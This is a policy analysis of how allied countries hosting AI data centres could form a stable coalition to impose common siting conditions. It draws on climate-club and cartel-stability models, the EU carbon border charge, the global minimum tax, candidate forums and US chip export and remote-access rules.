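About 70% of the change comes from what the United States would gain by levying the tariff on the remaining outsiders, and the rest comes from the harm it avoids. Most sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, which makes the threat to impose them less believable, but in this model a small tariff benefits the members.

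Nordhaus then simulated 44 versions of the club for 15 regions, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in. With mid-range tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. Hosts could likewise write a text so demanding that few of them adopt it.

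### The stability test

A cartel has a similar problem. Its members cut production to raise the price, while firms outside sell as much as they like at the higher price and so earn more than the members. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, worked out when such a group holds together. If *M*(*k*) is a member's profit when the cartel has *k* members, and *O*(*k*) is an outsider's profit, the cartel is stable when

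*O*(*k* − 1) ≤ *M*(*k*) and *M*(*k* + 1) ≤ *O*(*k*).

The first inequality means that no member gains by leaving, and the second that no outsider gains by joining. A cartel can be stable even though outsiders earn more, because a member's departure lowers the price for everyone, including the firm that left. In one example with identical firms, the only stable cartel had three members, regardless of the industry's size. A cartel that small can control a market of four firms but has very little effect in a market of a hundred.

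A country outside a host coalition resembles the firm outside the cartel, because it can pick up business that the members' rules drive away.

### Five hosts

Suppose there are five hosts. Each host that complies with the conditions loses 3 but gives every host, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all five comply, each gets 5 − 3 = 2. If one leaves, it loses nothing and still receives 4 from the others, while each remaining host gets 4 − 3 = 1. If no host complies, each gets 0.

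All five hosts therefore prefer a full coalition to none, but each would do better by leaving it. A host gives up 3 by complying and gains 1 from its own compliance, a net loss of 2 however many others comply, so no coalition passes the stability test. To pass, a coalition must offer its members a separate advantage worth at least 2 that they can withhold from non-members. If a host could also attract a project worth 1 by leaving, the advantage would have to be worth at least 3.

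The hosts could agree that the conditions take effect only when all five have signed. A host that refused would then get 0 instead of 2, so it would sign. But the clause would not stop a host from leaving later. The other four might threaten to dissolve the coalition if anyone left, but they would get 1 each by carrying on and 0 by dissolving it, so the threat is hard to believe.

The cost of complying probably falls as more hosts join, because companies have fewer alternative locations and can reuse the same paperwork. Suppose the cost is 3 for a host acting alone, and each new host that joins lowers it by 0.6 for every member. The last three columns of the table show what the newest member gains by joining, depending on the size of the separate advantage.

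| Members, including the newest | Cost to each member | No advantage | Advantage of 0.5 | Advantage of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.4 |

The coalition now has a tipping point. With an advantage of 0.5, a group of two breaks up because both members gain by leaving. A group of three could shrink or grow, since each member gains by leaving but a fourth host would gain by joining. In a group of four, no member gains by leaving, and the fifth host gains by joining. If the advantage is 1, three members are enough. Hosts could therefore agree that the conditions take effect once enough of them have signed to pass the tipping point, after which no member would want to leave.

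Whether real costs fall this steeply depends on who joins. If compute follows the pattern of carbon pricing, a slight increase in members' share of the world total would reduce leakage very little. But if Norway's main rival for a project is Sweden, Sweden's membership removes most of Norway's risk of losing it. A tipping point is therefore more likely among neighbours that compete for the same projects than between hosts as far apart as Norway and Japan.

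### What membership could offer

To give a host a reason to join and stay, an advantage must be worth more to it than the investment it loses by joining, which on the middle estimate of leakage is 54 megawatts of every planned gigawatt. The other members must also be able to deny that advantage to a host that leaves, without doing themselves much harm. Trade agreements may limit how far members can favour one another.

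**Shared fast-track approval.** If members shared approvals, a company that had passed the security and customer checks in Britain could use the same file in Canada. This would give hosts a reason to join that a national fast track does not, since any government can speed up its own permits without joining a coalition. On the Carnegie model's figures, each month saved on a 100-megawatt site is worth roughly $60 million to the company. Shared approval would be a cheap and credible incentive, because members would mainly have to provide staff and could stop accepting files from a host that left. However, it would not shorten the wait for a grid connection, which is often longer than the wait for approval.

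**Public contracts.** Members could agree to buy cloud services only from sites in member states that meet the conditions. A host that left would lose the chance to serve the other governments. However, governments keep much of their sensitive data at home, so few of these contracts would cross borders. Members would also have fewer bidders, and they could hardly refuse the big American suppliers while depending on them.

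**Access to members' cloud markets** is the closest equivalent to Nordhaus's tariff. Members could put a levy on AI services from sites that don't meet the conditions. This would matter a lot to a host such as Portugal or Norway, whose largest sites serve mostly foreign customers. A levy would raise revenue, whereas a ban would only deprive members' own businesses of services. But to apply the levy, officials would need to know which site had answered a query, and companies can switch work between sites very quickly. The US government would also see the levy as a charge on American exports. Market access is probably the most valuable of the four advantages and the hardest to make credible.

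**Pooled chip purchases.** Members could order chips together to seek a lower price or earlier delivery. If 80% of the €30 billion planned for the EU's gigafactories is spent on computing equipment, a 5% discount would save €1.2 billion. But a manufacturer that can sell every chip it makes has little reason to give a discount, and hyperscalers place bigger orders. Earlier delivery might be worth more than a lower price. Members would have to commit money years ahead. A host that left would lose its place in the next order but keep the chips it already had.

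Pooled purchases would also give members something to fight over. Nordhaus describes three countries that share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can vote for a new split of 110, 110 and 80, and the third can then offer one of the two a better deal, so no division is stable. EU members already compete over the gigafactories in much this way. Members do not have to divide up a shared approval, so it looks like the best advantage to start with, though it would probably be too small to hold a coalition together on its own.

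### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Nordhaus's tariff applies to whole economies, each with many exporters, but a host coalition would face a handful of companies, five of which own most of the world's AI compute. Any of the five could offer the most doubtful member a private deal just as the coalition neared its tipping point. But if the coalition persuaded two or three of them, it would cover much of its members' capacity without having to persuade thousands of small firms.

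A single large data-centre project could also tempt a host to leave, because the effect of a tariff builds up only over years. Suppose membership is worth 0.5 a year more to a host than leaving, and a company offers it a campus worth 10 if it leaves. The host would have to stay for 20 years before membership was worth as much as the campus. The members could reduce this temptation by agreeing that the conditions continue to apply to any site a host approves within three years of giving notice to leave. New sites take two to three and a half years to build, so most companies would not want to wait for the notice to run out.

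The biggest difference from Nordhaus's club is that the dominant state would be outside. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. He could also assume that outsiders needed access to the club's markets, whereas the allied hosts need American chips and models. The US government has already used trade to press for changes in technology rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU steel exports to US plummet 30 percent after Trump tariffs* reports that Washington told the EU to rethink its digital regulation if it wanted lower metal tariffs.

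### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has given other governments a reason to price carbon without first getting their agreement. Its own factories already pay for their carbon emissions. Since January 2026 importers have owed a matching charge on cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. The EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad, so a government that introduces its own carbon price can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) compares this incentive to a one-sided climate club.

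*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a Bruegel working paper, examined 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. After the European Commission previewed the EU's carbon border charge in 2019, countries more exposed to it announced more carbon-pricing policies. A one-percentage-point rise in exposure increased the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2%, mostly in richer countries. Governments were responding before anyone had paid the charge, since importers cannot buy the certificates used to pay it until February 2027, according to Viking Link's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*.

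*How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026) simulates a carbon price of $100 a tonne. If the EU acts alone without a border charge, its own emissions fall by 505 million tonnes, but world emissions fall by only 305 million. Adding the charge raises the worldwide cut to 399 million. When other governments are free to respond, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopt the carbon price, and the cut reaches 691 million. Three of the four are possible members of a host coalition, although their simulated response to a charge on steel is weak evidence of how they would respond to one on computing.

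The result also depends on what the charge covers. *The Potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to Foster Climate Cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that the charge in its existing form would produce only a modest coalition, and that later extensions could bring in every country except China, India and Russia. Nordhaus had doubted that charges based on carbon content would attract many members, partly because exports account for so little of some countries' emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. A levy on AI services would have a similar weakness, because it would matter a lot to a Norwegian site with customers in Germany but not to a Texas site with customers in Ohio.

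Hosts should collect information before asking for money, as the EU did with its carbon border charge. For just over two years, the EU only required importers to report emissions. It has no authority over foreign factories, so it had to develop a way to assign emissions to each product. The European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) records that about a tenth of early reports used actual figures instead of default values, rising to 53% by the second quarter of 2025. For shipments above 1,000 tonnes, the share was more than 90%. The EU also exempted imports below 50 tonnes a year, which removed about 90% of importers but only 1% of the emissions. A host coalition could likewise leave out small sites and still see nearly all the large training runs.

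The charge has also come under American pressure. In a trade framework with the United States, the EU promised to work on "additional flexibilities", which is vague and falls well short of an exemption. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *US-EU Trade Agreement No Sea Change for CBAM Yet* suggests that other countries may now ask for the same treatment.

### The global minimum tax

The minimum corporate tax is a closer parallel, because the host countries themselves agreed on a minimum rate to stop companies playing them off against one another. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, more than 135 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate.

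The agreement solves the five-host problem by making it pointless for one host to undercut the others. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 9%. Leaving some deductions aside, it owes a top-up of €6 million, which brings its total tax to €15 million. The host can collect the top-up itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". Failing that, other countries where the company operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule". The company pays the same total in every case, so a host that offers a lower rate loses revenue without attracting investment.

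President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2025, objecting that it gave other countries authority over American income. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax, section 899. On 28 June the G7 (2025) accepted that American companies should be fully excluded from both backup rules, on their domestic and foreign profits, and called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to the understanding. Every G7 country except the United States is a potential member of a host coalition. Canada also gave up its separate digital services tax at around the same time, according to EY's *G7 statement on Global Minimum Tax (Pillar Two); Canada rescinds tax*.

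In January 2026, 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption. Any country with suitable tax rules can apply for it, but only the United States qualified at first, according to the accounting network RSM. Hosts can still collect the top-up themselves, and the OECD says in *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) that this will remain a main way to protect their tax revenue. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the result flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The International Bar Association reported in September that several countries were still putting the tax into force.

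The floor is now weaker for American companies. If an American company earns the €100 million and the host declines to collect the €6 million, no other country can collect it under the two backup rules. The company may still owe tax under the United States' own minimum-tax rules, but hosts have regained some ability to attract American investment with a low rate. The governments plan a review to check for such distortions.

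A similar exemption would do more damage to a host coalition. American companies run so many of the large AI sites abroad that members would be unable to observe much of the compute they most wanted to see. They would do better to defend each host's powers over business on its own territory, which survived in the tax case. Siting conditions are an exercise of those powers, whereas a levy on AI services from Texas is much closer to the claims that the G7 gave up.

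The coalition could also copy the backup rules. If Portugal excused Microsoft from reporting a training run at Sines, Norway could demand the same details as a condition of Microsoft's next expansion at Narvik. Portugal would then gain nothing by being lenient, and no member would have to punish it. The specimen conditions already allow for this, because they require notice of a run's total size across all locations. But that total would include any part of the run in the United States, and Washington could object on the same grounds as it did to the tax. The members might then have to count only the computation done on their own territory.

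## Choosing the body that would set the conditions

A host coalition would need a forum to agree on its conditions and revise them, since each generation of chips would make the technical annex out of date. Several forums already bring most of the hosts together to discuss AI, but none was set up to regulate data centres, and the United States belongs to nearly all of them.

### Six tests for a forum

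The forum's members should be roughly the countries that compete for the same projects, and the forum should be able to bind them to enforce the conditions through their own permits, grants and laws. It would then not need the power to give orders to companies, which hardly any international body has.

The body needs technical staff to work out how much training a megawatt supports on each new chip and what counts as a serious incident. It also needs to make decisions quickly, which depends largely on the voting rule. Suppose a coalition has eight members, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of objecting to an update of the annex. Only 43% of updates would pass if every member had to agree (0.9⁸), compared with 96% if six votes were enough. Under unanimity, a company could also block an update by persuading just one government to object.

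The body's ability to keep secrets matters because operators would be giving it customers' names and the dates of unannounced training runs. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a Chatham House paper, points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails. If their secrets leaked, these companies would supply only what the law required.

The last test is whether the United States can block a decision. Most of the companies concerned are American, and the US government has already persuaded the rest of the G7 to exempt US companies from parts of the global minimum tax.

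### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the existing body whose subject is closest. AI safety institutes and similar offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten members include most of the main hosts, though Norway is missing and Germany takes part only through the EU. The network's mission statement, published under its original name (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), set four priorities: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and helping countries at all levels of development to take part. The members described themselves as technical organisations, promised to work within their existing mandates and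 did not plan to make rules.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and focused on the science of measuring AI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became Network Coordinator, which leads the work on best practice but has no stated authority over other members.

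The network's output since then has been entirely about method. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their uncertainty and consider how a model performs in different languages. The members left open what information evaluators should share, and could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A host coalition would have to settle both questions before its members could compare companies' test results.

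The members met again in Seoul in July and completed their guidance on automated tests, 20 months after the network's launch. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about testing methods while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to start by identifying the decision that a test should inform. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

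A host coalition could use much of this. Its conditions could require developers to follow the network's guidance when they submit test results before a large training run. The annex should cite a dated version of that guidance, so that members can decide for themselves whether to adopt each revision.

Setting the conditions, however, involves weighing the value of a training notice against the investment it might drive away, which is a political choice for ministers. The institutes generally have no power over planning, electricity or subsidies. Their expertise is in testing models, whereas most of the specimen conditions concern buildings, chips and customers. AISI also relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, because Britain has no law requiring them to. Developers might be less willing to do so if AISI also wrote their obligations.

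The American member, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would probably object anyway. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The new mandate it received in 2025 included working to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Siting conditions could easily count as such regulation.

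According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the centre's aims in the network are to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and it will keep advocating US interests there. The network publishes what its members agree on, so an American objection would probably be enough to stop a common rule.

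The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

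AISI has more money, but it too is under new oversight. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) reports that the prime minister put it under a new AI Taskforce in July. The Taskforce's chair reports to the prime minister, which brings the institute closer to him. But the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* describes the Taskforce's purpose as transforming public services and unlocking growth, which may not always fit well with testing for danger.

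### The G7 and the OECD

The G7 includes Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, but not South Korea or the Nordic states. It has no permanent staff and its statements are not binding. Tech Policy Press's *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* criticises the G7's turn towards promoting innovation and AI use, and argues that the allies are neglecting shared problems such as stolen model weights and attacks on data centres. A common security condition would address these problems. The United States will take over the presidency in 2027 and set the agenda.

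The OECD is a better fit. Its members include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, all five Nordic states and most of the EU. It has permanent staff who work on AI policy, and it runs the scheme under which AI developers report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct. It also has experience with company secrets, since tax authorities exchange confidential reports on multinationals under OECD standards.

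The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, but normally only if no member objects. A member that abstains is not bound and does not stop the others, so the United States could abstain and let the hosts go ahead, if it were willing. Reaching agreement could take years. Governments agreed on the outline of the minimum tax in 2021 and were still rewriting it for the United States in January 2026.

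### The G20 under Britain's presidency

The British government has put most of its effort into the G20. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that in September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. On 30 November he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants leaders to sign the Manchester Compact at a summit in November 2027.

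The G20's advantage over a group of allies is its wider membership, which includes the United States, India and Saudi Arabia. If every member applied the same conditions, companies would have few other places to build data centres. But the G20 works by consensus, its commitments are not binding, and President Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails. Operators would also resist sending customers' names to a forum that includes China and Russia.

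*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a December article from Chatham House, supports using the presidency to secure global guardrails against losing control of AI, but warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That seems right for Burnham's aim, because companies in those two countries develop the most capable models. A host coalition has a narrower aim, and Norway and Portugal can ask every data centre for the same form whether or not China approves.

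### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI models and critical minerals. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* lists the initiative's first partners as Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE, with Canada, the EU and Taiwan as guests.

About two dozen countries had joined Pax Silica by August, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2026). The non-binding agreement encourages members to work on joint projects and adopt export controls so that they depend less on adversaries, and it gives them access to shared investment opportunities. In June, 35 countries, including the Pax Silica members, signed a looser and largely symbolic "AI Opportunity Statement".

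Siting conditions agreed in Pax Silica would cover the UAE, which is a partner and one of the places where companies might otherwise put compute to avoid the conditions. But the US government leads the initiative and wants other countries to use American AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has called the push for home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". He is unlikely to welcome a proposal for new duties on American companies.

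Pax Silica could also make it harder to set conditions elsewhere. In July President Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which China promotes its open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Kazakhstan joined both this organization and Pax Silica. In August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter to tell the 35 signatories of Pax Silica that they could not remain in it while belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

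China's organisation is the obvious target. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, treats the letter as a choice between the United States and China, and a US official gave Reuters much the same explanation. But the draft does not name China, so its wording could cover other groups. A host coalition would not really duplicate Pax Silica, which sets no siting conditions, but the US government could still argue that the coalition's demands conflicted with its own.

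The Jerusalem Post reports that Reuters could not establish when the US government would send the letter or whether it would change the text first, so hosts should not treat the letter as settled policy. They could reduce the risk by applying the same conditions to Chinese operators and stating in them that members' commitments under Pax Silica still stand. Joining China's organisation would be much riskier, and it would give a host no say over the American companies that run many of the large foreign sites.

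### An arrangement centred on the EU

The EU is the only body here that can write rules binding companies directly. Most of its laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population, so a single government that wanted a private deal could not block them. Measures on land use can require unanimity, which is a reason to regulate how sites operate rather than where they are built. EU law also protects the secrets that companies give to regulators.

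Norway and Iceland would probably adopt an EU law on siting conditions through the European Economic Area. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea would have to accept a text they had no vote on. Canada did something similar when it joined the EU's defence-purchasing programme, but Canadian firms gained the right to bid for the programme's contracts, according to RUSI. The EU would need to offer a comparable reward for accepting siting conditions, perhaps access to its public cloud contracts.

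An EU law would also be slow. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the Commission proposed it. A developer who started building in Portugal or Sweden on the day of a new proposal could well have the chips running before the conditions took effect.

### A new small group

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, made the best-known case for small groups of countries in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He urged countries to build coalitions issue by issue, with "partners who share enough common ground to act together". The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) quotes the speech in support of "plurilateral" networks. He wants these networks to work alongside reformed global institutions, new agreements on global threats and more national capacity. RUSI thinks Britain and Canada should begin with practical projects and combine their expertise, resources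 and standards.

In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, proposed working with France, Germany and Canada. Burnham dismantled her department three months later. In October Chatham House observed that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, which suggests that a British initiative would have partners. No common siting conditions had resulted by early December.

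Kendall's four countries would not be enough for a host coalition, because they leave out Portugal and the Nordic states, which compete with Britain and Germany for projects. France and Germany also cannot sign some agreements on their own, because only the EU can conclude international agreements that would affect its common rules. The AI Act already sets a threshold for large training runs, so the EU would probably have to join any binding agreement that set another.

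A better founding group would be Britain, Canada, Norway and the EU. Japan and South Korea could help draft the text from the start and become full members once Britain could legally share incident reports with them. The members could let a large majority update the annex but require unanimous consent to change the main text.

Such a group would need few officials. Thirty staff at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $7.5 million a year, less than the budget of the American centre. The group could also borrow expertise, since Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries.

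No such arrangement exists yet, and each government would need domestic authority to apply the conditions. Washington could also easily split a small group by offering one member better terms. If four parties had to agree and one left, little of the coalition would remain for others to join.

### Working with Washington or separately

Advocates of middle-power cooperation disagree about how far to involve the United States. One camp wants to work with the United States because most of the world's AI compute is on American territory. Conditions that did not apply there would miss most large training runs, and US membership would do more than anything else to reduce leakage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the United States at the centre of their proposed coalition for similar reasons.

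In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman doubts that the middle powers can manage alone. He describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent, and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make them more so. If he is right, a separate group of middle powers might annoy the country that supplies its chips and models without becoming strong enough to resist it.

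The other camp doubts that Washington can be a partner in regulation at all. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, there was "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States when his administration cut off access to Anthropic's Fable model in June. In July Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) warned that access to American technology might be less stable than middle powers had assumed, or come with more conditions, and advised the new UK government to build leverage. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) drew a similar lesson from past cyber crises, in which middle powers did better when they worked together.

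A separate path could leave host countries dependent on Chinese models instead. Saif Khan, a former US official, told Axios that calls for sovereignty would probably push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. A host that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them, which gives it some protection. But the Taipei Times reports that Beijing is considering restricting overseas access to some of China's leading models, so future versions may not be available.

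The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Building enough chips and models to do without the United States would take many years and tens of billions of dollars, whereas a few dozen officials could agree on a common form for data centres. The hosts can start on the form while they still depend on American technology, provided that Washington doesn't punish them for it.

The main uncertainty is whether the US government would accept these conditions. In the minimum-tax dispute, it did not challenge host countries' power to tax local profits, so it might also object less to notices and security rules for local sites than to a levy or compulsory model tests. It would also gain from the security condition, because American companies own many of the model weights at these sites.

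The hosts could offer the United States observer status. American officials would see the drafts and could object to them, and the United States could join later, but it would have no veto. Some members might still want American agreement before they signed anything, and if the coalition accepted that, it would again have to wait for the United States.

### Scoring the forums and dividing the work

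The table scores each forum from 0 (poor) to 2 (good) on the six tests. The scores are judgements, and those for the small group are the least certain because nobody has created that body.

| Forum | Members | Power to bind | Staff | Speed | Secrecy | No US veto | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New small group | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| EU-centred arrangement | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
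| OECD | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| International Network | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| G7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pax Silica | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| G20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gap between the top two means little, because they would tie at 10 if the power to bind counted double. The last test matters more, because someone who thinks American participation is essential could reverse that column and give 2 points to each forum in which the United States has a seat. The OECD would then come first with 8, ahead of the small group and the International Network with 7 each, and Pax Silica would have 5. So even people who want to work with the United States have a reason to prefer the OECD to Pax Silica.

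No forum does well on every test, so dividing the work among them makes sense. The small group should write the conditions, vote on updates and decide who can join. The Commission could put the same text into its gigafactory contracts first and into EU law later. National regulators would enforce the conditions and hold the companies' confidential data, so that the group's staff handle as little of it as possible.

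The International Network could supply testing methods and connect experts during an incident. *Breaking the deadlock* recommends such contacts, modelled on Cold War hotlines and cybersecurity agencies' existing networks. The OECD could standardise the definitions and publish national totals for AI compute without revealing any single company's figures. Members could use Pax Silica to explain the security condition to the US government and make sure it did not mistake their group for a rival.

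Britain could use the G20 to win broader support for incident reporting and independent checks, both of which Burnham wants in the Manchester Compact. But the hosts shouldn't wait until the November 2027 summit to draft their own text. Almost a year of new permits would go through in the meantime, and Britain would have more to show the other G20 members if a few countries were already applying the conditions.

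## Fitting the conditions with US export licences

The advanced chips in a Norwegian or Japanese data centre are subject to US export law, whoever owns them. Host conditions would therefore apply alongside existing US obligations, some of which the US government changed in November 2026.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export regulations. They cover the first shipment out of the United States (an export), a later shipment between two foreign countries (a reexport) and some changes of owner or use within one country (an in-country transfer). A chip sent from California to Oslo is still covered if its owner later sells it to a company in Malaysia.

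Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so many never pass through the United States. The US government still claims authority over these chips because their makers use American technology, software or equipment. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* applies this authority to chips "destined to any location worldwide". The regulations also cover servers that contain the chips, and related software and technical information.

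Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on where the chips are going, who will receive them and what they are for. Where the buyer is headquartered can matter more than where the site is. A supplier needs a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary for a data centre in Ireland, but could sell the same chips to an Irish company without one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this headquarters rule has been the law since November 2023. "D:5" is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

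A licence can impose duties that last long after delivery. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) eased the policy on selling certain chips to China but attached conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and the recipient must check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS could attach similar terms to a licence for a site in Malaysia.

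BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended "validated end user" status to data centres in some countries. A data centre with this status can avoid separate licences. Under the regulations as they stood in August 2026, available on CustomsMobile, an applicant must have a credible plan or a good record on physical, cyber and staff security, on US export law and on human rights. It must also have no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies. The November rule amended this part of the regulations, so an applicant would need to check the current version.

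US officials can review an approved user's records and visit its site. They also check other buyers abroad, usually with the host government's cooperation. But BIS has few officers overseas, so it relies heavily on suppliers to investigate their customers and keep records.

### From country tiers to the November rule

BIS introduced the current chip controls in October 2022 and extended them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with generous exceptions for a top tier of countries, limits for a middle tier and continued restrictions on China and other embargoed countries.

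The top tier would have included only some of the allied hosts. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, it included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Norway and ten EU members, but not Portugal. Microsoft's capacity at Narvik in Norway would therefore have been in the top tier, and its capacity at Sines in Portugal would have been in the middle one.

For some shipments, buyers in the top tier would have had to promise not to send chips to other countries or rent out their computing power there. BIS would have had to receive the promise in advance if an order exceeded 253 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100-equivalent doing 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of

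1,000 × 16 = 16,000.

The 253 million units therefore correspond to about 15,800 such chips, or 19 megawatts.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and US allies protested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the following period as unclear, because the abandoned rule had also restated some older guidance. In May 2026, BIS was still clarifying which older duties survived.

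Throughout this time, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

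BIS closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which took effect before the public had commented. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. The rule came after a scandal at Nvidia, and Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response. TNW's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) reports that US officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

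The first main change is that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot escape the requirement simply by not asking.

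"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP, which is far below the size of a frontier training cluster:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100-equivalents, or about 0.9 megawatts.

Those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is about a quarter of the EU's threshold for training runs and less than a thirtieth of South Korea's.

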